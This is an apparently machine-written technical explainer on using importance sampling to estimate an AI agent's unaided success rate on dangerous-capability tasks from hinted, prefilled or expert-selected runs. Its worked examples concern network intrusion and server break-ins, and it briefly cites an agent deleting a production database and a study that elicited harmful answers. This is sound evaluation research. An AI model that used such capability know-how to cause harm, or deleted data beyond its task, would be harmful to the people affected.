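# Estimating an AI agent's unaided success rate from expert-assisted runs by importance sampling

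## Why assisted runs are used to estimate unaided success

An AI agent's unaided success rate is the probability that it completes a given task without help. Developers and outside evaluators estimate such rates before a model's release, especially for tasks that could do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. On hard tasks, the rate may be so low that every run the evaluator can carry out ends in failure. The evaluator can instead help the agent, for instance by giving it hints or having an expert pick among its attempts, and then correct the count of successes for that help. The correction uses importance sampling, a statistical technique for estimating the probability of rare events such as power blackouts or insurance company failures.

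### Agents, policies and trajectories

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, a program that sends the model prompts, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an agent as the model and the scaffold working together, so the same model in a different scaffold is a different agent.

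At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The agent's policy is the rule that determines these probabilities from the text so far. The unaided policy, p, is the agent's policy exactly as the evaluator tests it, with a fixed model, prompt, scaffold and sampling settings and no help. A trajectory records every token the model writes and every response from its tools in one run. Because the tokens are drawn at random, two runs at the same task can give different trajectories, and one may succeed where the other fails. The unaided success rate, μ, is the probability that a trajectory drawn from p completes the task.

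This makes μ a property of the whole set-up, not just the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that even innocent rewordings of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Why "no success seen" is not enough

An agent that fails a task in all fifty of its runs might have a success rate of one in a million or one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, it would fail all fifty runs about 95% of the time. For someone who can launch ten thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1% at the lower rate and nearly 100% at the higher rate.

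Models receive far more queries in ordinary use than in evaluation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a million queries a day, an output with a probability of one in a million occurs once a day on average. A single occurrence can also do more harm when the model is an agent. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the example of an agent deleting a production database, where the damage is serious even if the deletion was very unlikely on any one run.

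Very low success rates also matter as early warnings. Agent tasks consist of many sequential steps, so a slight improvement in the error rate can dramatically raise the overall success rate, as Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. An agent that gets each of twenty steps right half of the time completes the whole task about once in a million runs. If its successor gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task in a little over 1% of runs. Twenty runs of either agent would most likely all fail, although the second succeeds about twelve thousand times as often.

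Some threats don't require such precision. If each attempt is expensive, or a first failure alerts the victim, a success rate of one in a million is effectively zero.

### What plain sampling costs

The direct method is to run the agent N times and divide the number of successes by N. This estimate is right on average for any success rate μ, but when μ is small it takes a very large number of runs. An evaluator needs 1/μ runs to get one success on average, and has a 37% chance of seeing none in that many runs. Even one success would give only a rough estimate of the rate. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives the relative error (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by μ) as √((1 − μ)/(Nμ)). Holding it to 10% takes about 100/μ runs, or 10¹¹ runs for a success rate of one in a billion.

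Even if every run fails, the failures put an upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate is μ, then N independent runs all fail with probability (1 − μ)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of μ at which this probability falls to 5%, which is about −ln(0.05)/N, or roughly 3/N. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials of more than 30 patients in which nobody suffered the suspected harm. For small N, the exact expression, 1 − 0.05^(1/N), is better. With ten failures it gives a bound of 26%, while 3/N gives 30%.

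| Unaided success rate μ | Runs for one expected success | Failures needed to put the 95% bound at μ | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 299 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | about 3 million | about 100 million |

For a fixed number of runs, seeing no events provides less evidence about an event's rate the rarer the event is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of 520 harmless responses, which shift the odds between a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000 by a factor of only 0.77. A factor of 1 would be no evidence, and the factor moves closer to 1 as both rates fall.

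The numbers in the table are not achievable for long tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, for which the evaluators had five independent trajectories with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. If all five had failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 45%.

A published success rate of 0% can be even weaker evidence. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), in an audit of developers' own reports, points out that a figure of 0% with neither a denominator nor a rounding convention does not establish that the count was exactly zero. Anthropic also warns that when a frontier model fails all of a hundred trials, the usual cause is a broken task, not an incapable agent. An assisted success at least proves that the task has a solution the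 grader accepts.

### Correcting for the help

Expert help produces successes, but the success rate of assisted runs measures the agent and expert together, not the agent alone. Importance sampling uses the assisted runs to estimate the agent's unaided success rate. A die can illustrate how.

The probability that a fair die shows eight sixes in a row is (1/6)⁸, or about one in 1.7 million. If the die is loaded so that six comes up half of the time and each other face one time in ten, the probability rises to one in 256. Each six is then three times as likely as with a fair die, so eight in a row are 3⁸ = 6,561 times as likely. Counting each success as 1/6,561 of a success corrects for this exactly, because 1/256 × 1/6,561 = 1/1,679,616 = (1/6)⁸. Ten thousand series of eight rolls with the loaded die yield about 39 successes, while the fair die would need about 65 million series to yield as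 many.

The assisted agent plays the part of the loaded die. Let q be the assisted policy, meaning the same agent with help, from which the evaluator actually draws the runs; statisticians call such a distribution the proposal. For a trajectory τ, let s(τ) be 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it does not. Then

μ = Σ p(τ) s(τ) = Σ q(τ) × [p(τ)/q(τ)] × s(τ) = E_q[(p/q) × success],

where the sums run over all trajectories and E_q stands for the average over runs drawn from q. The middle step only multiplies and divides by q(τ). The ratio w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ) is the importance weight of the trajectory: its probability without help divided by its probability with help. Computing an average under p from samples of q in this way is a change of measure. In practice the evaluator draws N assisted runs, adds up the weights of the successful ones and divides by N. Failed runs add nothing to the sum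 but still count towards N.

The estimate is unbiased, so over many repetitions of the experiment it averages to exactly μ, however strong the help. This requires coverage. At a minimum, as Owen states the condition, q must give some probability to every successful trajectory that p can produce. In the die example, if eight ones in a row also count as a success, the true rate doubles. But if the loaded die never shows a one, the estimate still settles at (1/6)⁸, half the true rate, and the recorded rolls contain no sign of the error. If the die shows a one very rarely instead of never, the estimate is again unbiased in theory, but hardly any experiment of realistic size will contain eight ones in a row, and such a series would have an enormous weight. In practice, q must therefore give adequate probability to every route to success, not merely more than zero. Owen remarks that importance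 sampling done well can turn a problem "from intractable to easy", but that it can also produce an estimate with infinite variance.

### From milestones to importance sampling

Evaluators used assisted runs to measure weak agents before they had the correct importance weights for them. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini models for dangerous capabilities with a series of fallback methods. They began with full runs. If none succeeded, they split the task into milestones, started the agent at each milestone as though it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplied the success rates of the parts. Where the agent could not get past a milestone, an expert chose among continuations generated by the model, and the evaluators converted the amount of help into a probability. As a last resort, they computed the probability that the model assigned to a human-written solution.

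Splitting a task into milestones can make a small number of runs look like strong evidence. On a task called "Implement paper", two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. According to Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, the DeepMind team reported a 97.5% upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. Forty failures at the whole task would have given a bound of about 9% at the same confidence level. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption that the agent must pass these four milestones, in this order, to succeed.

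Højmark and colleagues tested that assumption on ten tasks that an agent could solve often enough to measure its success rate directly, with 100 full runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. When they counted a full run as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, the true rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval for one task. When they graded only the final answer, as an evaluator concerned with real harm would, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. On a scavenger hunt through a series of folders, the agent succeeded in 79% of runs, while the milestone estimate was 39%. Agents skip steps, reorder them or find routes that nobody planned for. An error in this direction is a problem for safety evaluations because it makes the agent look less capable than it is.

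Expert choice needs no fixed list of milestones, and Højmark and colleagues saw that it already had the form of importance sampling. The expert's picks define a proposal distribution, so the correct weight for an assisted run is p/q, but the DeepMind team had used a different factor. Højmark and colleagues also recommended other techniques for rare events, including weighted ensemble sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) has since applied this technique to language models. It samples every token from the original model instead of a proposal, and periodically moves the sampling budget towards the partial outputs that seem most likely to reach the rare event.

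### Chance in the prompt and chance in the output

The identity with p/q holds for any source of randomness, and its first well-known use for rare outputs of language models concerned random prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran small models at temperature 0, where a model always writes its most probable next token, so a given prompt either produces the target token or does not. They drew prompts from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of English words, and estimated how often the model would produce a particular token. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion random prompts per model and distribution, and kept targets with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls, in which plain sampling would usually find no cases. Their p and q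 were distributions over prompts, and the proposal q gave more weight to prompts that raised the model's score for the target token. Importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations, and both did better than plain sampling.

When an agent repeats a task, the prompt stays the same, but the tokens the model samples and the results its tools return can vary, so a small number of runs can miss rare outcomes. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When the model always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched their brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, at probabilities of around one in ten thousand. Yang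 and colleagues have estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion on smaller models.

In both studies, p and q are distributions over what the model writes, as they are for an assisted agent. But Angell and colleagues changed the model's activations, Yang and colleagues changed its weights, and both teams worked with single pieces of text. An expert who assists an agent instead intervenes from outside the model, at many points in a long run that involves tool use.

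## How an assisted run is reweighted

An importance weight is the ratio p(τ)/q(τ). Both probabilities depend on how likely each tool was to respond as it did, which an evaluator usually can't compute. These tool-response probabilities are the same in p(τ) and q(τ), so they cancel out of the ratio, leaving only probabilities that the model outputs.

### From a run to a product of token ratios

In a run, the model and its tools take turns. The model writes some text a₁, such as a piece of reasoning and a command, a tool returns a response o₁, the model writes a₂, and so on. Let x be the prompt and Hₜ the history, meaning everything that the model and the tools have produced before turn t. If π stands for the model's probabilities and T for the tools', the unaided agent produces the run τ with probability

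p(τ) = Π π(aₜ | x, Hₜ) × T(oₜ | Hₜ, aₜ),

where the product runs over all turns. Now suppose the evaluator adds a hint h to the prompt. The hint changes what the model is likely to write, but a given command still has the same effect, so T stays as it was:

q(τ) = Π π(aₜ | x, h, Hₜ) × T(oₜ | Hₜ, aₜ).

In the ratio p(τ)/q(τ), every tool term appears once above the line and once below, and all of them cancel:

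w(τ) = Π π(aₜ | x, Hₜ) / π(aₜ | x, h, Hₜ).

The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The weight is therefore the product, over all the tokens the model wrote, of each token's probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026) write out the same cancellation for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make its successful attempts more likely, in *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems*.

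The ratio can be used even if tools respond at random, provided they respond with the same probabilities in assisted and unaided runs. This condition fails if, for example, the helper also repairs a broken tool. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that the environment's responses are deterministic once the tool calls are fixed, in which case the model's tokens determine p(τ) itself, not just the ratio.

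A tool response affects the probabilities of the tokens that follow it but adds no factor to the product, however long it is. Yang and colleagues make this point about a model's input. For example, 2,000 tokens of reasoning add 2,000 factors, while a log file of 50,000 tokens adds none.

The reasoning tokens belong in the product even if the grader looks only at the final answer, so Angell and colleagues use the joint probability of reasoning and answer for models that reason before they reply. Suppose a hint leads the model to work out a password. Once the password appears in its reasoning, the model will almost certainly type it, with or without the hint, so the command's tokens have ratios close to 1 and nearly all of the hint's effect is in the ratios of the reasoning tokens.

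Angell and colleagues also give a formula for conversations of several turns, as a proposal for future work. A simulated user takes the place of the tools:

w = Π p(xₜ | c₁, …, cₜ, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | c₁, …, cₜ, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the xₜ are the model's replies and the cₜ are the user's messages. The same simulator writes the messages in both cases, so its probabilities cancel just as the tools' do. Their formula has the same conversation above and below the line because the help is inside the model: p and q are two different models reading the same text. With a hint, p and q are the same model reading two different texts.

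### Scoring a run with the hint removed

In a single pass over existing text, a language model can compute the probability of each token given the tokens before it. To get the numerator of the weight, the evaluator deletes only the hint from the prompt in the assisted run's record, then runs the model over the record to get the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. A second pass with the hint restored gives the denominator. The evaluator needs to compute weights only for successful runs, since failed runs add zero to the estimate whatever their weight.

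Several methods for training models with hints use the same ratio, because hints produce successes on problems that are otherwise too hard, but the finished model must work without them. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) gives hints on problems where every unaided attempt has failed, and divides each token's probability without the hint by its probability with the hint. *Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that runs Python code to crop, enhance and measure images. The code's outputs stay in the history for both probabilities, but only the agent's own tokens count towards the ratio. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio for the whole run, covering both reasoning and actions, with agents that handle customer-service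 requests or plan trips.

These methods are designed for training, and some of their steps would bias an estimate of μ. Nath and colleagues, for instance, clip ratios that are too far from 1 to keep each update to the model small, but the clipped ratios no longer multiply to p(τ)/q(τ).

### A worked example

Suppose a successful run depends on three decisions: which file to open, which flaw to exploit and which command to issue. For simplicity, also suppose that every other token is as likely with the hint as without it, so its ratio is 1.

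| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the hint | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Probability without the hint | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0012 |
| Ratio | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.0033 |

The weight is 0.0033, so each such success counts as about one three-hundredth of a success. If 12 of 40 assisted runs (30%) succeed, all with this weight, the agent's estimated success rate without the hint is 12 × 0.0033 / 40 ≈ 0.001, or about one run in a thousand.

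If the agent made the same three decisions in all twelve successful runs, and no other route to success exists, its true unaided success rate is 0.0012. The estimate is a little low because the hinted agent succeeded in 30% of its runs, while its expected rate was 36%. Without the hint, an evaluator would need more than 800 runs on average to see one success.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, work with the logarithm of the same quantity. Their "hint reliance" is the log-probability of a run with the hint minus its log-probability without it, which equals −log w. They prove that

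μ ≥ (success rate with the hint) × exp(−average hint reliance of the successful runs).

The exponential term is the geometric mean of the successful runs' weights. Their ordinary mean, which gives μ, is never smaller. When all the weights are equal, as in the example, the bound is exact. With two weights of 0.01 and 0.000001, the ordinary mean is about 0.005 and the geometric mean is 0.0001, so the bound is fifty times too low.

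In their training procedure, Xia and colleagues divide hint reliance by the length of the run, so that long runs don't look worse than short ones. This shortcut is also unsuitable for estimating the success rate. In the example, dividing hint reliance by three would raise the weight from 0.0033 to 0.15 and the estimate from 0.001 to 0.045.

### What each form of help implies for q

The denominator must describe how the evaluator actually produced each token, and this differs from one form of help to another.

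| Form of help | Probability above the line | Probability below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Hint in the prompt | Model without the hint | Same model with the hint |
| Prefilled text | Model's probability of the prefilled tokens | 1 for each prefilled token |
| Steered or fine-tuned copy | Original model | The copy, reading the same text |
| Message that a person sends during the run | Model without the message | Same model with the message |
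| Text that a person types in the agent's place | Model's probability of that text | The person's probability of typing it, usually unknown |

A hint can suggest a direction or supply part of the solution. Xia and colleagues contrast "try factoring the left-hand side" with a hint that states the factored expression. A run that follows the first hint contains a step the model might well have found alone, so its weight is likely to be larger. The second hint produces more successes, but each has a smaller weight. On one of their geometry problems, the success rate was 13% with an 18-word hint to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it, and 38% with a 108-word hint that set up the algebra.

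**Prefilled text** is the beginning of the model's reasoning or answer, which the evaluator writes and the model continues. The evaluator deletes hints before scoring because they are not part of the unaided run. Prefilled text has to stay, and the model has to score it, because the unaided agent would have had to write it itself. The denominator for these tokens is 1 because the evaluator always supplies the same ones. *ADHint* (2025), a training method that starts a model off with the opening of a stronger model's solution, likewise sets the sampling probability of the borrowed tokens to 1. An evaluator who leaves the prefilled tokens out of the weight measures how often the agent succeeds when given that opening, and can overestimate μ by many orders of magnitude.

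**Steered and fine-tuned copies.** An altered copy of the model runs in the same context as the original, so the evaluator computes the probability of the same record under both models and divides the original's by the copy's. Yang and colleagues distinguish between altering the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities, its internal activations, and its weights. Changing the weights is the most flexible option, because one change affects the model's behaviour at every later step in a way that depends on the text so far. However, it requires access to the weights, whereas hints and prefilled text require only control of the context and access to the token probabilities.

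A person watching the run may send the agent a message, such as "look in the backup folder", which acts as a hint given partway through. For the agent's tokens after that point, the evaluator divides their probability without the message by their probability with it. The evaluator doesn't need to know how likely the person was to send the message, as long as the decision depended only on the run so far. This is because we can imagine an unaided run in which the same person writes messages that the agent never sees. The person's probabilities then appear in both p and q and cancel, like those of the tools.

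If the person instead types a command as though the agent had written it, the command is part of the run, and the denominator of its weight factor is the person's probability of typing exactly that text. This probability is rarely known. The evaluator can replace it with 1, which never makes the weight too large because no probability exceeds 1, so the resulting estimate is, on average, a lower bound on μ. If the person chooses among continuations that the model has written, q depends on the rule for choosing as well as on the model.

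### Runs that mention the hint

An assisted agent may write "the hint says to check the backup folder" and then succeed. With the hint in its context, that remark is ordinary. Without the hint, the remark has nothing to refer to, and its probability may be one in 100 million. Even if the unaided agent could have made every other decision in the run, this remark alone would lower the weight of the earlier example from 0.0033 to below 10⁻¹⁰.

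The tiny weight is correct, because the unaided agent almost never produces that run, though nearly all the runs in the sample may be like it. Suppose the assisted agent succeeds in 36% of its runs, as in the earlier example, and mentions the hint in 95% of its runs. Successes that don't mention the hint then weigh twenty times as much as before, which keeps the estimate unbiased, but a sample of forty runs contains fewer than one of them on average. About half of such samples will contain none, and their estimates of the success rate will be practically zero.

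An evaluator can reduce the problem by adding an instruction not to refer to the hint. The instruction is part of h, so the evaluator removes it along with the hint when computing the numerator. Cutting the remarks out of the finished record is not a valid alternative, because the assisted agent could have written many records that differ only in their remarks and yield the same edited text, and the denominator would have to sum the probabilities of them all.

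Copying has a similar effect. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that agents with a complete list of actions in their context copied 71–89% of their actions word for word from the list. The effect on the weight depends on what the agent copies and when. If an agent copies an eight-digit order number from the hint before looking it up, the unaided agent would have had to guess it, so the weight shrinks by a factor of about 100 million. If the agent first retrieves the order, the number is in the tool's response, which stays in the history with or without the hint, so the ratio is close to 1.

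Some models refer to hints they have not received. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) counts how often models that were trained with the help of reference solutions refer to a solution, answer key or hint that is not there. For such a model, a remark about a hint is more probable under p, so it lowers the run's weight less. The evaluator therefore has to compute the ratio from the model under test rather than discard every run that contains the word "hint".

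### Human-written solutions as lower bounds

The most extreme form of help is a complete human-written solution, or golden solution, which the Google DeepMind team used as a last resort. In this case, q gives probability 1 to the solution g and 0 to every other text. If the tools always respond in the same way, every run is identical and has weight p(g)/1 = p(g), so the estimate is p(g) however many times the evaluator repeats the run.

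This estimate has no sampling error, but it fails the coverage requirement almost completely. The success rate μ is the sum of the probabilities of all successful runs, and p(g) is one term of that sum, so it is a lower bound on μ. If the model assigns the solution a probability of 5%, the agent succeeds at least 5% of the time. If the probability is 10⁻²³, μ could still be anything from 10⁻²³ to nearly 1.

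Probabilities like 10⁻²³ are normal for solutions of realistic length. A model that gives each of 500 tokens a probability of 0.9 gives the whole text a probability of 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³. The same agent may still solve the task in half of its runs, using different words each time. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* notes that trajectory probabilities decay exponentially with length, which makes any fixed cut-off uninformative. The number of possible texts also grows exponentially with length. Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token sequences.

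The bound is even lower when the solution is written in a human's style. An agent that always reasons before it acts will give almost no probability to a list of bare commands, even if it would issue the same commands after reasoning. The evaluator can raise the bound by adding the likelihoods of several different solutions, since each is a separate term of the sum, but a few extra terms make little difference when the sum has trillions.

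### Help that covers only the start of a run

A golden solution wastes most of its probability on details that don't matter. The evaluator can instead fix only the first part, the prefix, and let the unaided agent continue from there. The prefix has the weight p(prefix), as with any prefilled text. After it, the agent reads the same context under p and q, so every later ratio is exactly 1. If k of N continuations succeed, the estimate is

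p(prefix) × k/N.

Suppose an expert writes the first step of an attack, which the unaided agent would write word for word once in 10,000 runs. If 12 of 40 continuations succeed, the estimate is 0.0001 × 0.3 = 0.00003. This still estimates a lower bound on μ, because it leaves out every success that begins differently. But it counts all the ways of finishing the task after that first step, so on average it is at least as high as the likelihood of any single solution with the same beginning. The calculation assumes that the tools respond afresh during the prefix. If the evaluator also fixes a tool response that could have come out differently, the probability of that response no longer cancels.

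If the model writes the first part itself, with help, the runs are no longer restricted to a single beginning. In one version of this, which Angell and colleagues call "model switching", a steered copy writes the first tokens of an answer and the original model writes the rest. An evaluator can do the same with a hint by deleting it from the context after the first few turns. The weight then has factors only for the tokens the model wrote while it had the hint, and q covers every beginning that the helped model can produce.

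In the three-decision example, an evaluator could withdraw the hint after the first decision. The agent would then take the successful route with probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.048, and the weight would be 0.02/0.8 = 0.025. Forty runs would produce about two successes with this weight, while forty runs with full help would produce about fourteen with a weight of 0.0033. The estimate averages 0.0012 under both designs. Full help is more precise here because there is only one successful route, so every success has the same weight. When successful runs differ, their weights can diverge further with each turn that includes the hint, so withdrawing it early can improve precision even though fewer runs succeed.

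### Hints drawn at random

An evaluator who doesn't know which hint will work can prepare several and choose among them at random. Let αⱼ be the probability of choosing hint j, and qⱼ the distribution of runs with that hint. There are two natural ways to weight a successful run:

- by the hint used: p(τ)/qⱼ(τ), where j is the hint that the agent received;
- by the mixture: p(τ)/(α₁q₁(τ) + α₂q₂(τ) + …), which includes all the hints the agent might have received.

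The first estimate is right on average only if the agent could still take every successful route under every hint. The second requires only that each successful route be possible under at least one hint. Suppose an agent can break into a server by guessing a weak password (route A) or by finding a key in a backup (route B). Hint 1 is to attack the login page and leave the backups alone, and hint 2 is to look through the backups. The evaluator uses each hint half the time.

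| | Route A | Route B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided probability | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Probability with hint 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Probability with hint 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
| Probability under the mixture | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Average estimate, weighting by the hint used | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Average estimate, weighting by the mixture | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Weighting each run by the hint it used counts only half of route B's contribution to the success rate. A success by route B with hint 2 gets the weight 0.002/0.4 = 0.005, which would be correct if all the runs had used hint 2. But half of them used hint 1 and could not take route B, and they still count towards N. Weighting by the mixture of the two hints gives the same success a weight of 0.002/0.2 = 0.01, which corrects for those runs exactly.

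A language model seldom gives a text a probability of exactly zero, so suppose that with hint 1 the agent takes route B once in a million runs. Weighting by the hint used is then unbiased in theory but misleading in practice, as with the die that very rarely shows a one. A successful run that takes route B despite hint 1 has a weight of 2,000, so one such run among forty gives an estimated success probability of 50, although a probability can't exceed 1. With mixture weights, that run counts for 0.01, like any other success by route B.

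Even when every hint covers every route, mixture weights are the better choice. *Efficient Multiple Importance Sampling Estimators* (2015) includes the theorem that, with equal numbers of samples from each proposal, mixture weights never have a higher variance than weights based only on the proposal that produced each sample. The survey *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) adds that it is best to fix the number of samples from each proposal in advance. Here, that means running each hint twenty times instead of tossing a coin to choose the hint for each of forty runs. The formula for the weights stays the same.

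Reweighting requires the evaluator to score each successful run once without a hint and once with each hint on the list, so twelve successes and five hints take 72 passes. Some other mixtures require more work. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) combines samples from several distributions that favour unusual outputs of a small story-writing model. Each distribution contains an unknown constant, and all the constants have to be estimated together before any weight can be computed. A model with a hint has no such constant, because its token probabilities already add up to 1.

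The mixture requires a complete list of hints and their probabilities. A person who sends messages during a run provides neither, so the evaluator has to weight by the messages actually sent. The estimate then omits part of the contribution from any route that some of those messages would have prevented the agent from taking.

It helps to include "no hint" as an entry on the list. If a tenth of the runs are unaided, the mixture gives every run at least a tenth of its unaided probability, so any run the unaided agent could produce remains possible and no weight can exceed 10. Angell and colleagues instead mix the original model with the steered copy at every token. This also keeps all those runs possible, but it limits only the ratio for each token, and the product of these ratios over a long run can still become very large.

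## Expert choice among the model's own attempts

An expert can guide an agent by choosing among several possible next messages that the agent generates at each step. The run then continues from the chosen message. Every token still comes from the unaided policy, so the correction for the expert's help depends only on how the expert chose, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how likely a person was to type a particular command.

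### How expert best-of-N measures help

The DeepMind team called its version of this procedure expert best-of-N. At each step, the evaluator samples N continuations from the same history. Each continuation is the agent's whole next message, such as some reasoning and a command. The evaluator removes duplicates and ranks the rest by the probability the model assigns to each whole message. The expert reads down the list and takes the first continuation that seems likely to make progress.

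The DeepMind team measured the expert's help in bits. Picking the continuation at rank i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, which is 1 bit for the first on the list, 2.6 for the second and 6.8 for the tenth. Højmark and colleagues trace this formula to information theory, where it takes −log₂ r bits to identify an item that had probability r. The DeepMind team assumed in advance that the expert would pick rank i with probability 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1 over an endless list. Converting the total number of bits back into a probability gives the estimate

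μ ≈ Π 1/(iⱼ(iⱼ + 1)),

where iⱼ is the rank that the expert picked at step j.

On long tasks the totals become very large. Riviere, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma 2*, report totals for ten tasks related to self-proliferation, such as setting up a language model on a cloud server. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, needed 12,462 bits of help to solve all ten, while Gemini 1.5 Pro needed 11,046 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra 13,026. Ranking the three models by the number of milestones they passed gives the same order, so the totals may be useful for comparing models on a fixed set of tasks. However, 12,462 bits would correspond to a probability of about 10⁻³⁷⁵¹.

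### Why the factor is not p/q

If every continuation the agent might write at some step is equally useful, the expert's choice gives no help there, and the factor for that step should be 1. But 1/(i(i + 1)) is at most 1/2, even when the expert takes the first continuation on the list. Ten such steps therefore lower the estimate by a factor of at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Højmark and colleagues use this to show that no other conversion from bits to probabilities would work either. Adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task hardly changes the success rate, but each step adds at least one bit. With enough steps, the easy task's total matches that of a hard task, so the same number of bits corresponds to two very different success rates.

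On hard steps the factor can also be too large. Suppose the only useful continuation is a short command that the agent writes 10% of the time, and that it otherwise writes one of countless long, useless messages. Longer texts generally have lower probabilities, so the command ranks first whenever it appears. With 16 samples it appears 81% of the time, and the expert's pick then gives a factor of 1/2, even though the agent gets the step right only 10% of the time. The method therefore doesn't give a lower bound on μ.

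### The test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested expert best-of-N on the same ten tasks as the milestone method, so they already had the true success rates. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 for four tasks and GPT-4o for the other six. They carried out three expert runs per task, with 16 continuations at each step. They left failed expert runs out of the average because a probability of zero would correspond to infinitely many bits. Leaving out failures can only raise the average, but the estimates were still too low on all ten tasks.

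The same researchers proposed an alternative, the Expert Completion Ratio. The expert counts how many of the N continuations make progress, then continues with the best one. The estimate for a run is the product of the fractions that made progress, slightly smoothed so that ten out of ten does not count as certainty. Duplicate continuations stay in the count, and an unfinished run counts as zero.

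| Task | True rate, final answer only | True rate, every milestone in order | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Debugging program | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.298 |
| Marathon pace | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.000 | 0.082 |
| Collatz sequence | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.138 | 0.648 |
| Secret Santa | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.017 | 0.364 |
| Scavenger hunt | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.004 | 0.367 |
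| Food sales | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.055 | 0.696 |
| Fibonacci square | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.017 | 0.366 |
| Freon volume | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.002 | 0.239 |
| Double then double | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.004 | 0.984 |

In the last task the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on, for eight milestones. It succeeded in 96% of its runs, but expert best-of-N gave an estimate of 0.004. The formula gives this value (1/2⁸ = 0.0039) for eight steps if the expert takes the first continuation every time. The estimate for the agent script task was twice as high, although the agent solved that task in only 3% of its runs.

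The Expert Completion Ratio was much closer to the true rates for the final answer, with an average error of 0.20 against 0.55 for expert best-of-N. It was still too low on eight of the ten tasks, most of all on the freon task, where it gave 0.24 and the true rate was 0.91. Some of these differences may be chance, since each estimate rests on only three runs. The test also gives little evidence about rare successes, because even the hardest task had a success rate of 3%.

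### A correct weight for a random pick

One change to the Expert Completion Ratio removes the bias that comes from its way of choosing: the expert's pick has to be random. The procedure at each step is:

1. Sample N continuations independently from the unaided policy, and keep duplicates.
2. Have the expert mark each one as acceptable or not, and let K be the number of acceptable ones.
3. If K = 0, end the run and count it as zero.
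4. Otherwise pick one of the K at random, each with the same probability, multiply the weight of the run by K/N and continue.

A run that completes the task contributes the product of its K/N factors, and any other run contributes zero. The evaluator averages over all runs, including the zeros.

To see why this works, let g(a) be 1 if the expert accepts continuation a and 0 if not. Let V(a) be the probability that the unaided agent, having written a, goes on to complete the task through acceptable steps only. Given N samples a₁, …, a_N, the procedure picks each acceptable one with probability 1/K, so the expected contribution is

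(K/N) × (1/K) × Σ g(aᵢ)V(aᵢ) = (1/N) × Σ g(aᵢ)V(aᵢ).

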